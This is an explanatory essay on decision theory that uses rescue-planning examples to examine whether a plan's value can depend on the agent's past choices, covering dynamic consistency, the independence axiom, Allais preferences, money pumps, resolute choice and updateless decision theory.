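# Should a plan's value depend on when you could have chosen it? Outcomes, past choices and updateless decision theory

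## What does it mean to judge a plan by its outcomes?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know for certain what will follow from each option. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, according to how much she wants it. She multiplies each number by the probability of the outcome, adds the products, and takes the option with the largest sum. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the sum for an act A as

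EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ)

where O₁ is the outcome of the act if the world is in state S₁, and Cr is the agent's credence, or degree of belief. If the aim is to save lives and every life counts equally, the utility of an outcome can simply be the number of people saved. An even chance of saving ten people, and otherwise nobody, then comes to five expected lives.

An agent often learns something before she has to act. She can prepare with a plan, or policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation in which she might have to choose. Statisticians call this a decision rule. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give the example of a doctor who chooses treatments based on symptoms. The patient's outcome depends only on the disease and the treatment, but the doctor sees only the symptoms, so her rule has to assign a treatment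 to each set of symptoms.

Suppose two officials, Ada and Boris, are each in charge of a rescue. Ada can choose her plan in the evening, before anyone knows where the danger will be. Boris hears of the emergency the next morning, after a report has come in. They have different decision opportunities, meaning moments at which an agent can choose with the information she has then. Both are considering the same plan, and as of the evening it had the same chances of saving the same people. Is the plan worth the same to both?

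On the outcome-only view, plans with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, whatever choices the agent had earlier. Someone who rejects this view thinks that a plan's worth can depend partly on the agent's history, for instance on what she could have chosen earlier but did not.

This question is complicated by the fact that Boris no longer has the evening's probabilities. He has updated, meaning he has replaced his prior probabilities, the ones he held before the report, with probabilities conditional on what he has observed. So the question has to be about either a common standpoint or how Ada and Boris rank their options. In ordinary cases, both versions of the question lead to the same advice.

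### An ordinary case

A river is about to flood. With probability 0.6 the water hits the north, where 100 people are at risk, and with probability 0.4 it hits the south, where 60 are. The rescue service has one fleet of boats, which can reach only one place in time and will save everyone there. Before the boats have to leave, the service receives a report of the flood's location, which is always right. A plan assigns a destination to each of the two possible reports, so there are four plans.

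| Plan | Saved in a northern flood (0.6) | Saved in a southern flood (0.4) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the boats where the flood is | 100 | 60 | 84 |
| Always send them north | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Always send them south | 0 | 60 | 24 |
| Send them where the flood is not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ada compares the values in the right-hand column and adopts the plan in the top row because its value, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, is the highest. Boris bases his choice on the report. If it names the south, his probability for a southern flood rises from 0.4 to 1, he compares 60 lives with none, and he sends the boats south. If it names the north, he compares 100 with none and sends them north. Either way, he does what Ada's plan requires, although he never adopted it.

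The number Boris gives the plan has changed from 84 to 60 or 100 because the 84 was an average over both possible reports, and he now knows which one came. The change doesn't show that the plan has become better or worse.

Ada and Boris still agree if the report is fallible. Suppose it names the right place 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the flood is in the south and the report names the south is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that the flood is in the north and the report wrongly names the south is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. For a southern report, sending the boats south adds 0.32 × 60 = 19.2 expected lives to Ada's plan, and sending them north adds 0.12 × 100 = 12, so she writes down "south". Boris, who already has a southern report, divides both probabilities by 0.44, the total probability of such a report. He expects to save about 43.6 people by sending the boats south and 27.3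 by sending them north, which are Ada's figures scaled up by the same factor.

If the accuracy drops to 70 per cent, the figures for a southern report become 16.8 for the south and 18 for the north. Ada's best plan is then to send the boats north whatever the report, and Boris will also send them north after a southern report.

### Why the plan and its steps agree

The reason is a piece of algebra. Let w be a possible world, a complete way for things to turn out, with prior probability P(w). Let o(w) be the observation that the agent makes in that world, and u(w, a) the utility of taking action a there. The expected utility of a plan is a sum over worlds:

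V(plan) = Σ_w P(w) · u(w, plan(o(w)))

Now group the worlds by what the agent observes in them:

V(plan) = Σ_o [ Σ_{w with o(w) = o} P(w) · u(w, plan(o)) ]

Each square bracket depends on the plan only through plan(o), the action the plan assigns to observation o. The agent can therefore maximize the whole sum by maximizing each bracket separately. In the flood case with the reliable report, the maximum is 60 for the northern-report bracket and 24 for the southern-report bracket, for a total of 84. Updating on o divides every P(w) inside the bracket by P(o) and sets the probability of all other worlds to zero. Since P(o) is the same whichever action the agent takes, updating doesn't change which action is best.

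All of this requires that the result in a world depend only on the action the agent takes in response to her observation there. The notation u(w, a) already builds in this condition, because u takes a single action as input rather than the whole plan.

The agent must also be free to choose an action for each observation separately. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) makes this a formal assumption: if two rules are feasible, so is the rule that follows one of them on some observations and the other on the rest. Without it, the best plan can differ from the best action after an observation simply because the choice of plans is restricted. If the rescue service can issue only a single order in advance, "north" or "south", then "north" is the better order, but anyone who was free to act on a southern report would send the boats south. And if an observation has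 prior probability zero, its bracket is zero for every action, so choosing the best plan does not determine what to do there.

Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if the choices she prefers when the time comes agree with the plan she preferred beforehand. Lim and Park define dynamic consistency for a pair of criteria, one for ranking rules before the data arrive and one for ranking actions afterwards. The pair is dynamically consistent if every rule that is optimal beforehand prescribes, with probability one, an action that is optimal afterwards. An agent who has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule meets this standard in any decision problem of the kind they study, a result Lim and Park treat as well known.

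Economists have also argued in the other direction, from dynamic consistency to updating. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating", and Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved the connection within expected utility theory. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) contains a version in which the agent may be mistaken about how her evidence arises. If she has expected-utility preferences before and after a signal, she is dynamically consistent exactly when one can represent her as a Bayesian with some subjective view of the process behind the signals. A dynamically consistent agent can therefore be quite wrong about how reliable the flood report is, provided that she plans and acts on the same false belief.

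Planning and acting also agree when choices come one after another. Suppose that in the evening Ada must station the boats in the north, in the south, or at a depot between the two. From the depot they can reach either place after the reliable report, but because of the delay they save only nine people in ten. *Why MEU?* distinguishes a myopic chooser, who treats each choice as if it were the only one, from a sophisticated chooser, who considers what she will do later. A myopic Ada sees no value in the depot, because boats that stay there save nobody. A sophisticated Ada reasons backwards. She foresees that from the depot she would follow the report and save either 90 people or 54, for an expected 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 54 = 75.6 lives, against 60 for the north and 24 for the south. She therefore keeps the boats at the depot, as she would if she had listed every complete plan and picked the best.

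The two main theories of rational choice rank the options the same way here, so it does not matter which one Ada and Boris accept. In causal decision theory (CDT), as *On Functional Decision Theory* describes it, an agent considers what might happen if she chose each option and weighs the possible outcomes by their probability. In evidential decision theory (EDT), she ranks each option by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that she takes it. The rankings agree because sending the boats south does not move the flood and gives no evidence about where it is beyond what the report already gave.

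### How timing can start to matter

Three features made the flood case easy. The officials rank options by expected value. What happens in a northern flood doesn't depend on what they would have done in a southern one. And in every world, exactly one official receives exactly one report and decides. If any of these features is missing, it can matter whether the agent chooses before or after the news.

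An agent who cannot settle on a single probability may consider a set of them and, instead of ranking options by expected value, choose the one whose worst case over the set is best, a rule known as minimax. Grünwald and Halpern discuss an example by Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Beforehand, the chance of heads on the second toss is one half. After the first toss, it could be anything from 0 to 1, because the agent has no idea how the tosses are connected. Suppose a rescue will save two lives if the second toss is heads and lose one if it is tails. Beforehand, the plan "attempt the rescue whatever the first toss shows" has an expected gain of half a life on every probability assignment in the set, and no other plan has a better worst case. But after the first toss, whether it shows heads or tails, the worst case of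 attempting the rescue is the certain loss of a life, so the agent calls it off, as she could foresee from the start.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining an opponent who picks the probabilities. If he has to pick before the first toss, he cannot make the second toss come up tails in every case, because that toss has to be fair. If he can wait until he has seen the first toss, he can always pick tails. They show that the conflict disappears when the set of probabilities is "rectangular", which roughly means that every belief in the set about what the agent will observe can be combined with every belief in the set about what follows from each observation. In the coin example, a rectangular set would have to include the case in which the second toss is sure to be tails, so the agent would give up the one thing she knew about that toss, which is that it is fair. Galanis (2019),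 in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, states more generally that preferences sensitive to this sort of ambiguity must violate either dynamic consistency or what economists call consequentialism, the principle that preferences after the news do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule can keep both.

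Even for such a person, the structure of the problem can make the best plan differ from the best action after the report. Suppose the boats can save only 80 of the 100 people in the north unless the inhabitants of some islands off the southern coast come to help. The islanders will help only if the service would, in a southern flood, send its boats to the islands, where they would save 50 people, instead of to the southern town, where they would save 60. A plan that favours the town saves an expected 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72 lives. One that favours the islands saves an expected 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, so Ada should adopt it. But when the report names the south, Boris no longer expects a northern rescue, and by his updated probabilities he does better to save 60 people in the town. The sum no longer splits into a separate part for each report, because the number saved in a northern flood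 depends on what the plan does after a southern report.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula that allows for such cases: EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E)·U(E). Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the agent implements f. Every term depends on the whole mapping, so the agent has to find the best f before she can look up her action. A decision theory is updateless if it tells the agent to take the action that belongs to the best plan as judged from a prior standpoint. An updateful agent takes the action that is best by the probabilities she holds after updating. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, observes that the two approaches lead to identical policies "in normal problems". In line with the algebra, he distinguishes cases in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does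 given the inputs she actually got from cases in which it depends on what she would do given any input. The best-known cases of the second kind involve a predictor, who reliably foresees what the agent would choose and acts on it. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent receives a gain after one result of a coin toss only if she would accept a smaller loss after the other.

These cases also weaken the usual defence of updating, which is that acting on updated probabilities carries out the best plan. That defence gives Boris no reason to act on his updated probabilities when he considers whether to abandon the islands. He needs some other reason to base his decision on them.

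Finally, the function o(w) assigns one observation to each world, but the number of deciders may vary between worlds, and some worlds may have none. Suppose a northern flood sets off an alarm at one station and a southern flood sets off the same alarm at three, with an official at each who must decide alone. From the evening standpoint, one can still add up the results of a plan that all the officials follow. But an official who hears the alarm does not know which station she is in, and it is disputed whether hearing it should make her think a southern flood more likely. This is an example of anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists or about which observer one is.

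If she follows CDT, the right answer to her question need not lead her back to the best plan. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption, that there is a simple decision problem in which CDT does not select the only policy that is optimal beforehand, on any "faithful" theory of self-locating belief (belief about where and who one is). *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) studies games whose players forget what they knew. What a player gains by changing her action can be measured either from her current situation onwards or from before the game began. The paper favours the second measure for teams and AI agents, partly because of how the two treat points that the player never reaches. An action at such a point makes no difference to her expected utility from the start, but to calculate from that point onwards she would need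 beliefs about being somewhere she is certain not to be.

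## Why should earlier chances to choose not change a plan's value?

Ada and Boris agreed about the flood partly because both rank options by expected value. An official who ranks them in another way may want one thing in the evening and another the next morning, even if she knows every probability and no predictor is watching her. Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, argues that such an official is not trying to steer the future in any consistent direction.

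Fallenstein starts from a well-known argument for the axioms of decision theory. If an agent violates one of them, someone may be able to charge her a penny at 11:59 to swap option A for option B, and another penny at 12:01 to swap back. Fallenstein found this impressive but not conclusive, because an agent could limit her violations to situations where nobody can exploit her. Her choice at 12:01 would then depend on whether she had a chance to decide differently at 11:59. But suppose she wants to save as many lives as possible, and must choose between plans with different probabilities of saving different numbers of people. Fallenstein doubts that whether the agent could have chosen at 11:59 affects which plan is better at 12:01.

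The example has no numbers, but it is easy to supply some once the axioms are in place.

### The independence axiom

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among prospects satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, lists the standard four. Completeness means that, of any two prospects, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Continuity means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than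 Y and some other gamble between them is worse. The fourth axiom is independence, which in its most straightforward form reads:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if getting X with probability p and Z otherwise is at least as good as getting Y with probability p and Z otherwise.

This must hold for all prospects X, Y and Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. If two options differ only in what happens with probability p, the agent should rank them by that difference and ignore what they have in common.

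Fallenstein treats continuity as a convenience. Someone violates it if she refuses to accept any probability of endless torture, however small, to save lives. But she still has a utility function for the concern that matters most to her, and she uses the number of lives saved only to break ties.

Independence is the controversial axiom, and Fallenstein defends it with an example. Omega will toss a fair coin on Saturday. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has to leave, in which case it cancels the game and sends everyone a book. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and the choice makes no difference if it doesn't, so one should bet on heads without knowing which will happen. Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis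 more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, one should raise its probability before seeing the result. The same should hold for how attractive an action is.

### An Allais case in lives

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published choices in which many people violate the axiom. Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008) uses a version with prizes of $24,000 and $27,000, which can easily be adapted into a rescue scenario.

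Suppose a storm has cut off 270 people beyond a mountain pass. The pass will open overnight with probability 0.34. If it stays shut, they will all die. If it opens, a rescue team can take route A, which is certain to save 240 of them, or route B, which has a 33/34 chance of saving all 270 and a 1/34 chance of saving nobody.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| In the morning, if the pass is open | 1A: 240 saved for certain | 1B: 270 saved with probability 33/34 |
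| In the evening, before anyone knows | 2A: 240 saved with probability 0.34 | 2B: 270 saved with probability 0.33 |

The bottom row is a 0.34 chance of facing the top row, since 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33. According to Yudkowsky, most people who face the dollar version prefer both 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. A reader who looked up an analysis of the experiments replied that the results vary a good deal, and that in 43 per cent of the experiments the most popular choice was option B both times.

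No utility function fits the pattern. Preferring 1A means that

U(240) > 33/34 · U(270) + 1/34 · U(0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66 · U(0) gives

0.34 · U(240) + 0.66 · U(0) > 0.33 · U(270) + 0.67 · U(0),

so 2A must be better than 2B. This does not assume that every life counts equally. An official who does count lives equally prefers route B both times, since it saves an expected 262 people against 240 in the morning and 89.1 against 81.6 in the evening. An official who cares less about each further life saved may prefer route A both times. What neither can do is prefer 1A and 2B.

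An official with those two preferences wants the team to take route B until she learns that the pass is open, and then she wants it to take route A. Yet she has learned nothing about either route, and her evening plan applied only if the pass opened. In *Zut Allais*, a follow-up post, Yudkowsky traces the reversal to the way people perceive differences between probabilities. The step from 0.33 to 0.34 feels smaller than the step from 0.99 to certainty, although both are one percentage point. Once the official learns that the pass is open, 0.33 and 0.34 become 33/34 and 1, so she changes her mind if she gives extra weight to the step to certainty.

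Allais thought the pattern counted against the independence axiom rather than against the people who chose that way. Mongin (2019) takes Allais's phrase "the experimental definition of rationality" to mean that experiments can help determine which hypotheses are acceptable as norms. If they can, the pattern's popularity is some evidence against independence, and a defender of the axiom has to explain what is wrong with choosing that way.

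### The money pump and a way out

The usual explanation is that letting earlier chances to choose change a plan's value costs the agent money. Suppose Ada is on duty in the evening and again in the morning, and has the Allais preferences. The standing order is route A, and each change of the order costs a small fee. In the evening she pays to change it to route B. If the pass opens, she pays to change it back, and has spent two fees to end up with the order she started with. If the pass stays shut, she has spent one fee on an order that nobody will carry out. Either way, she would have done better to leave the order alone. She is a money pump, an agent who can be made to lose money through a series of trades she wants.

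A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a gap in this argument. If Ada knows herself, she foresees that she will change the order back, so she doesn't pay for the first change. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds the same flaw in the textbook money pump, which works against someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A only if they don't look ahead.

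Gustafsson describes a pump that also works on a sophisticated chooser. Adapted to the rescue, it gives Ada another option in the evening. She can send the team at once to the start of route B, but it will then have room for only 269 people and be unable to switch to route A. If she waits, she expects to choose route A once the pass opens, so waiting gives her a 0.34 chance of saving 240. She prefers a 0.33 chance of saving 270 to that, and unless the preference is very slight, she also prefers a 0.33 chance of saving 269. She therefore sends the team, although waiting and then choosing route B would save one more person whenever route B succeeds. She gives up the chance to save that person only to prevent herself from choosing route A in the morning, when she would want to.

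She can avoid being exploited if she sticks to her evening plan and takes route B in the morning, even though she would choose route A if she were deciding afresh. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

The drawback appears when Boris, who has the same preferences, comes on duty in the morning and finds the pass open. He had no chance to plan, so he takes route A. Ada would take route B, even though the people, the pass and the two routes are the same. If Boris also took route B, he would give up his preference for 1A over 1B. If Ada took route A, she would again have a reason to pay to commit herself in advance. To keep both preferences and avoid exploitation, an agent has to rank 1A above 1B if she had no earlier chance to choose, and below it if she had one.

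### Is the price too high?

If nobody can tell in advance which 30 people route A would leave behind, each person's chance of survival is about 89 per cent on route A and 97 per cent on route B. These chances don't depend on what Ada could have done the night before. One can argue for route A because it is certain to save many people, or for route B because it will probably save 30 more. If an official cares only about how many people survive, either argument is as strong for Boris as for Ada.

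Several of Yudkowsky's commenters replied that certainty has a value of its own. If every life counts equally, that value would have to exceed 22 lives for 1A to beat 1B, because route B saves an expected 262 people. Anyone who accepts such a figure still has to explain why certainty is worth that much on Boris's morning but not on Ada's.

This consequence is easier to accept if the official also cares about other things. Perhaps Ada promised the families that the team would take route B. Fallenstein's theory allows for this, because it defines an outcome as all the information about the world, past, present and future, that matters to what the agent wants for its own sake. "240 saved and a promise broken" is then a different outcome from "240 saved". Ada and Boris therefore face different prospects, so they can choose differently without violating the outcome-only view. Fallenstein's example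 is a manager, Alice, who gives her employee Bob a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a project he would have loved, but didn't.

One limit is that Fallenstein wants the agent to state her aims as properties of the world, without reference to whoever is deciding. In an exchange under the post, Fallenstein imagines two AI systems with the same preferences, one of which controls the world's nuclear weapons. Neither wants to blow up the Earth, but each prefers a universe full of paperclips if it could have blown up the Earth, and a universe full of staples if it could not. The two systems would therefore work toward different outcomes, even though their preferences are stated identically. Ada and Boris would have the same problem if she favoured route B because she had an earlier chance to choose and he favoured route A because he had none. If they were on duty together,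 they would give the same team opposite orders. If Ada instead wants officials to keep their promises to families, Boris can want that too, and he will then want her to take route B.

Fallenstein argues that a theory which lets people care about anything can still rule some things out, because there are many things people don't care about. The argument applies to an official who lets her past options decide which route the team takes while admitting that they don't matter to her in themselves, but not to someone who does care about them. Fallenstein doubts that people would, on reflection, want such preferences, but is wary of calling the preferences irrational.

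One commenter raised a different worry, that when agents with different aims bargain, their ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. A group, or a person torn between several values, may then have no coherent direction. Fallenstein answers that people should decide how to trade off their values instead of leaving it to a bargaining formula. For groups, Fallenstein offers only the intuition that members with fixed bargaining power should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

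### What the argument assumes

Fallenstein assumes the outcome-only view. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot support this view, because the theorem also assumes it. Fallenstein calls it "not at all a mild assumption", though most presentations build it into the definitions. The reason for accepting it is that the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, and the probabilities measure how likely the action makes each outcome, so nothing else seems able to make one action better than another.

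The outcome-only view doesn't by itself imply independence. Suppose a third official, Clara, gives extra weight to certainty. She prefers 1A when facing the choice in the top row of the table and 2B when facing the one in the bottom row, whatever happened before. She satisfies the outcome-only view because her history never changes how she ranks identical prospects. But she is dynamically inconsistent, because her evening plan conflicts with her morning preference.

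The outcome-only view leads to independence only if we add that plans and later choices must agree. Suppose Clara prefers 1A to 1B on a morning with no history. The outcome-only view then requires her to prefer 1A on a morning that follows an evening of planning, too. If her plan has to agree with that preference, then in the evening she must prefer "route A if the pass opens" to "route B if the pass opens". These plans have the same probabilities of the same outcomes as 2A and 2B, so she must prefer 2A to 2B. The question about lives is therefore an objection to Ada, who keeps to her plan only by letting her history matter. An objection to Clara needs the money pump, or some other reason why plans and later choices should agree.

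### An argument without an exploiter

Gustafsson gives such a reason in a sequential dominance argument, which is meant to show that certain preferences would force an agent to act against her own preferences in some series of choices. For the rescue, the argument needs only two premises. The first, the Principle of Prospect Guidance, is that at any point the agent can reach, she would not follow a plan if she prefers the prospect of another plan available to her there. The second, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality.

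In the evening, Clara can follow the plan to take route A if the pass opens or the plan to take route B. She prefers 2B to 2A, so Prospect Guidance forbids following the plan for route A. But following the plan for route B means taking that route once the pass is open, when she prefers 1A to 1B, and Prospect Guidance forbids that too. She violates the principle whatever she does, so by Preferential Invulnerability her preferences are irrational, even though nobody has offered her a trade.

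Clara might object that the plan for route B is not a real option, because she knows that she won't carry it out. This reply fails under Gustafsson's definition, on which a plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally, whether or not she will. Ada has a better reply. Prospect Guidance requires her to choose in the morning by the prospects ahead of her, but she denies that only those prospects count, because she has a plan to keep. The argument rules out her way of choosing only if one already accepts that the past is irrelevant at that point.

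The classic Allais gambles need a longer argument. The agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. She also prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Gustafsson lets a coin decide which of these two choices she faces, and makes every outcome of the gamble she prefers slightly worse, but by so little that she still prefers it. She therefore takes the worsened gamble whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, this plan gives her a 50 per cent chance of about $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of about $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of about $0. Taking the other gamble each time would give her the same chances of the same amounts without the reductions. The argument also assumes that a strict preference survives some small worsening, and that one prospect is better than another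 if each of its outcomes is better than an equally likely outcome of the other. Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger dominance principle.

These arguments don't yet establish expected utility theory. Suppose X is better than Y. The two-premise argument shows only that a gamble between Y and Z must not be better than a gamble between X and Z with the same probabilities. The two gambles could still be equally good. Gustafsson constructs a deliberately implausible theory in which this happens. Some outcomes are good, some are neutral and some are "cancelling". A prospect's value is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one. But an even gamble between a good outcome and a cancelling one has value zero, and so does an even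 gamble between a neutral outcome and a cancelling one. The theory satisfies the other three axioms but is not a version of expected utility theory.

Gustafsson excludes such ties by making X slightly worse but still better than Y. If the two mixtures were equally good before, the one with Y is now better than the one with the worsened X, so the two-premise argument applies. This step needs transitivity and a stronger dominance principle, and full independence also needs completeness. Gustafsson doubts that a sequential dominance argument can establish completeness, so the case for expected utility needs a different argument for it.

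### Can the same outcome occur twice?

All of these arguments assume that the same outcome can occur at several points in a series of choices. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022), doubts that this is always possible. If an outcome must include everything the agent cares about, it may include facts about what she chose earlier. If Ada cares about keeping to her plan, "240 saved by route A, as planned" cannot happen after she has planned to take route B. The argument that she and Boris rank identical prospects differently then doesn't apply, because their prospects aren't identical.

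Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a similar problem, because it requires preferences over every lottery between outcomes. Schwarz's textbook discusses a mother who wants to give a treat to one of her two children and thinks it fairer to toss a coin. For her, one outcome is that the daughter gets the treat without any chance process, and another is that the son does. A lottery between these outcomes is impossible, because the lottery would itself be a chance process. With richer outcomes, an official may also show the Allais pattern, preferring 1A and 2B, and still maximise expected utility, if "nobody saved, after an avoidable risk" is worse than "nobody saved". Schwarz sees nothing incoherent in wanting predictable results. But when outcomes include such details, the theorem no longer provides an argument for maximising expected utility.

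Schwarz suggests a repair that starts with an agent who cares only about money, so that any two worlds in which she is equally rich are equally good to her, and more money is always better. For her, the lotteries and series of choices are possible. A decision rule that makes her lose money she could have kept is a bad rule for her. If there is one general rule for connecting beliefs and desires with choices, it cannot be a rule that fails for her. Maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that passes this test. Schwarz presents this as a sketch. One gap is that we cannot simply stipulate how much each amount of money is worth to the agent. An agent who ranks gambles by the expected square root of her winnings satisfies all the axioms, even if each extra pound is worth the same to her. We have to assume that the utility function the theorem supplies correctly measures what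 she wants.

The same holds for lives. An official who prefers route A in both the evening and the morning is safe from every pump described here, so these arguments cannot show that she should count each life equally. But Fallenstein's agent, who wants only to save as many people as possible, is the kind of simple agent that Schwarz's repair requires. She considers any two worlds with the same number of survivors equally good, so the same outcomes can occur on Ada's morning and on Boris's. Her indifference between those worlds does not settle how she should rank gambles between them, because someone could still hold that the risk she may take with people's lives depends on the risks she has already run.

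## Can past risks and past choices reasonably count?

Ada and Boris gave different orders on the same morning because she had made a plan and he had not. The argument against her rested on the assumption that nothing in the past could affect which route was now better. Several economists and philosophers reject that assumption.

Its best-known defender is the economist Peter Hammond. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he studies decision trees, diagrams whose branch points are choices by the agent or events outside her control. He calls behaviour consequentialist if any two trees that offer the same possible consequences lead the agent to choose the same ones, whether she decides everything at the start or step by step. At each point she must also choose as she would if the tree began there, so only the consequences she can still reach matter. Hammond proves that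 behaviour that meets both conditions satisfies the independence axiom and, if it is also continuous, maximises expected utility.

Clara breaks Hammond's rule because she would order route B in the evening but choose route A once the pass is open, although the two trees offer the same results. Ada also breaks it when she takes route B because she planned to, since she would choose differently if her story began at the open pass.

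Hammond, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Isaac Levi, calls it "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" that "acts are valued by their consequences". His own rule requires more than that, and Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) separate it into parts in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Consequentialism, in their narrower sense, means that a choice depends only on what could happen later. Reduction means that the agent ranks a plan carried out in stages as she would rank a single choice with the same results. An agent who combines both with dynamic consistency has to evaluate her options event by event, as independence requires, so anyone who rejects independence has to give up at least one of the three.

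### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up consequentialism. Once the pass opens, the risk that it would stay shut is over, and for Hammond that risk no longer matters. Machina replies that for someone who violates independence, a risk she has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and what a person has consumed can affect what she wants next.

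This leads to a definite rule. Suppose an event with probability p has happened, the agent must now choose between prospects X and Y, and she would have faced Z if the event had not happened. She prefers X to Y now exactly when, beforehand, she preferred

p · X + (1 − p) · Z to p · Y + (1 − p) · Z.

She keeps Z in the comparison although it can no longer occur. This makes no difference if her preferences satisfy independence, but it can reverse her choice if they don't.

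In the rescue, p is 0.34 and Z is the death of all 270 people. An official with the Allais preferences therefore compares a 0.34 chance of saving 240 with a 0.33 chance of saving 270, even after the pass has opened. She prefers the second, so she takes route B as planned, and nobody can charge her one fee to change the order and another to change it back.

Under Machina's rule, Boris should also take route B, because the pass might have stayed shut on his night too. It doesn't matter that he was off duty, since the rule takes account of the risk but not of whether the agent could have chosen earlier. If we judge plans by the evening's probabilities, Ada and Boris both rank them by their outcomes alone, which fits the outcome-only view. Machina denies only that the morning's probabilities are enough to settle what to do in the morning.

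But a version of Fallenstein's question about lives also applies here. Suppose there are two valleys, each with 270 people beyond an open pass and the same two routes out. In one valley the pass might have stayed shut overnight, and in the other it was never in danger. Machina's agent sends the team by route B in the first valley and by route A in the second, although everyone's prospects are now the same. She can say that in the evening nothing could make a rescue certain in the first valley, so she had less reason to favour the safe route. Someone who cares only about how many people survive may wonder why that still matters once the pass is open.

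The approach has a further limit, which Border and Segal (1994) show in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*. Even on Machina's definition, a dynamically consistent agent with differentiable preferences comes arbitrarily close to maximising expected utility after an event of low enough probability. Preferences are differentiable if, roughly, small changes in a prospect's probabilities change its value almost in proportion. When p is tiny, both mixtures in the rule are close to Z, so the agent ranks X and Y almost as an expected-utility maximiser would, though her utilities may still depend on Z. Most real situations result from a long series of events that were jointly very unlikely, so if she counts all the risks along the way, she will depart from independence very little.

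### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, Ada's way of keeping to her plan, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent does what she planned, so she is dynamically consistent no matter how she ranks plans. Hammond's proof doesn't show that she must satisfy independence, because it also assumes that she ignores the parts of the tree she can no longer reach.

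In *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) illustrate this with an investor who will build either a wind farm or a small nuclear reactor after a presidential election. She ranks her four plans as follows.

| Rank | If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind farm | Wind farm |
| 2 | Reactor | Wind farm |
| 3 | Reactor | Reactor |
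| 4 | Wind farm | Reactor |

If she would build a wind farm after a Democratic win, she also wants one after a Republican win, since she ranks the top plan above the one below it. If she would build a reactor after a Democratic win, she wants a reactor after a Republican win. So what she wants after one result depends on what she would have done after the other. This violates a postulate of the statistician Leonard Savage that plays the role of independence when the probabilities aren't given.

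She can still carry out her favourite plan if, after the election, she compares the two projects while holding fixed what she would have done after the other result. Grant and colleagues call this resolute conditioning, and prove that an agent who does it always wants to follow through on the plan that was best beforehand.

She may also stick to a plan that was not the best. Suppose another investor would most like to build reactors whoever wins, would next prefer wind farms whoever wins, and likes either mixture least. If she has adopted the wind farm plan, she will keep to it after either result, because switching to reactors after only one would give her a mixture. Grant and colleagues show that "decomposable" preferences, and only those, rule this out. Roughly, preferences are decomposable if two changes to a plan, one to what it does in some event and one to what it does in all other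 cases, never improve it together when neither would improve it alone.

It is harder to say whether a resolute agent should act differently from someone who never had the earlier choice. If Ada must take route B because she adopted a plan, that reason doesn't apply to Boris, so he may take route A, which conflicts with the outcome-only view. Suppose instead that she must take route B because the plan offered the best prospects as of the evening. Then adopting the plan was only a means of carrying it out, and the same prospects give Boris a reason to take route B.

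A defender of the first answer can say that people who keep to their plans do better over time, because they don't have to give anything up to bind themselves. This is a good reason for Ada to become a reliable planner, but it doesn't explain why route B would be better for the villagers on her morning than on his.

### One kidney and two patients

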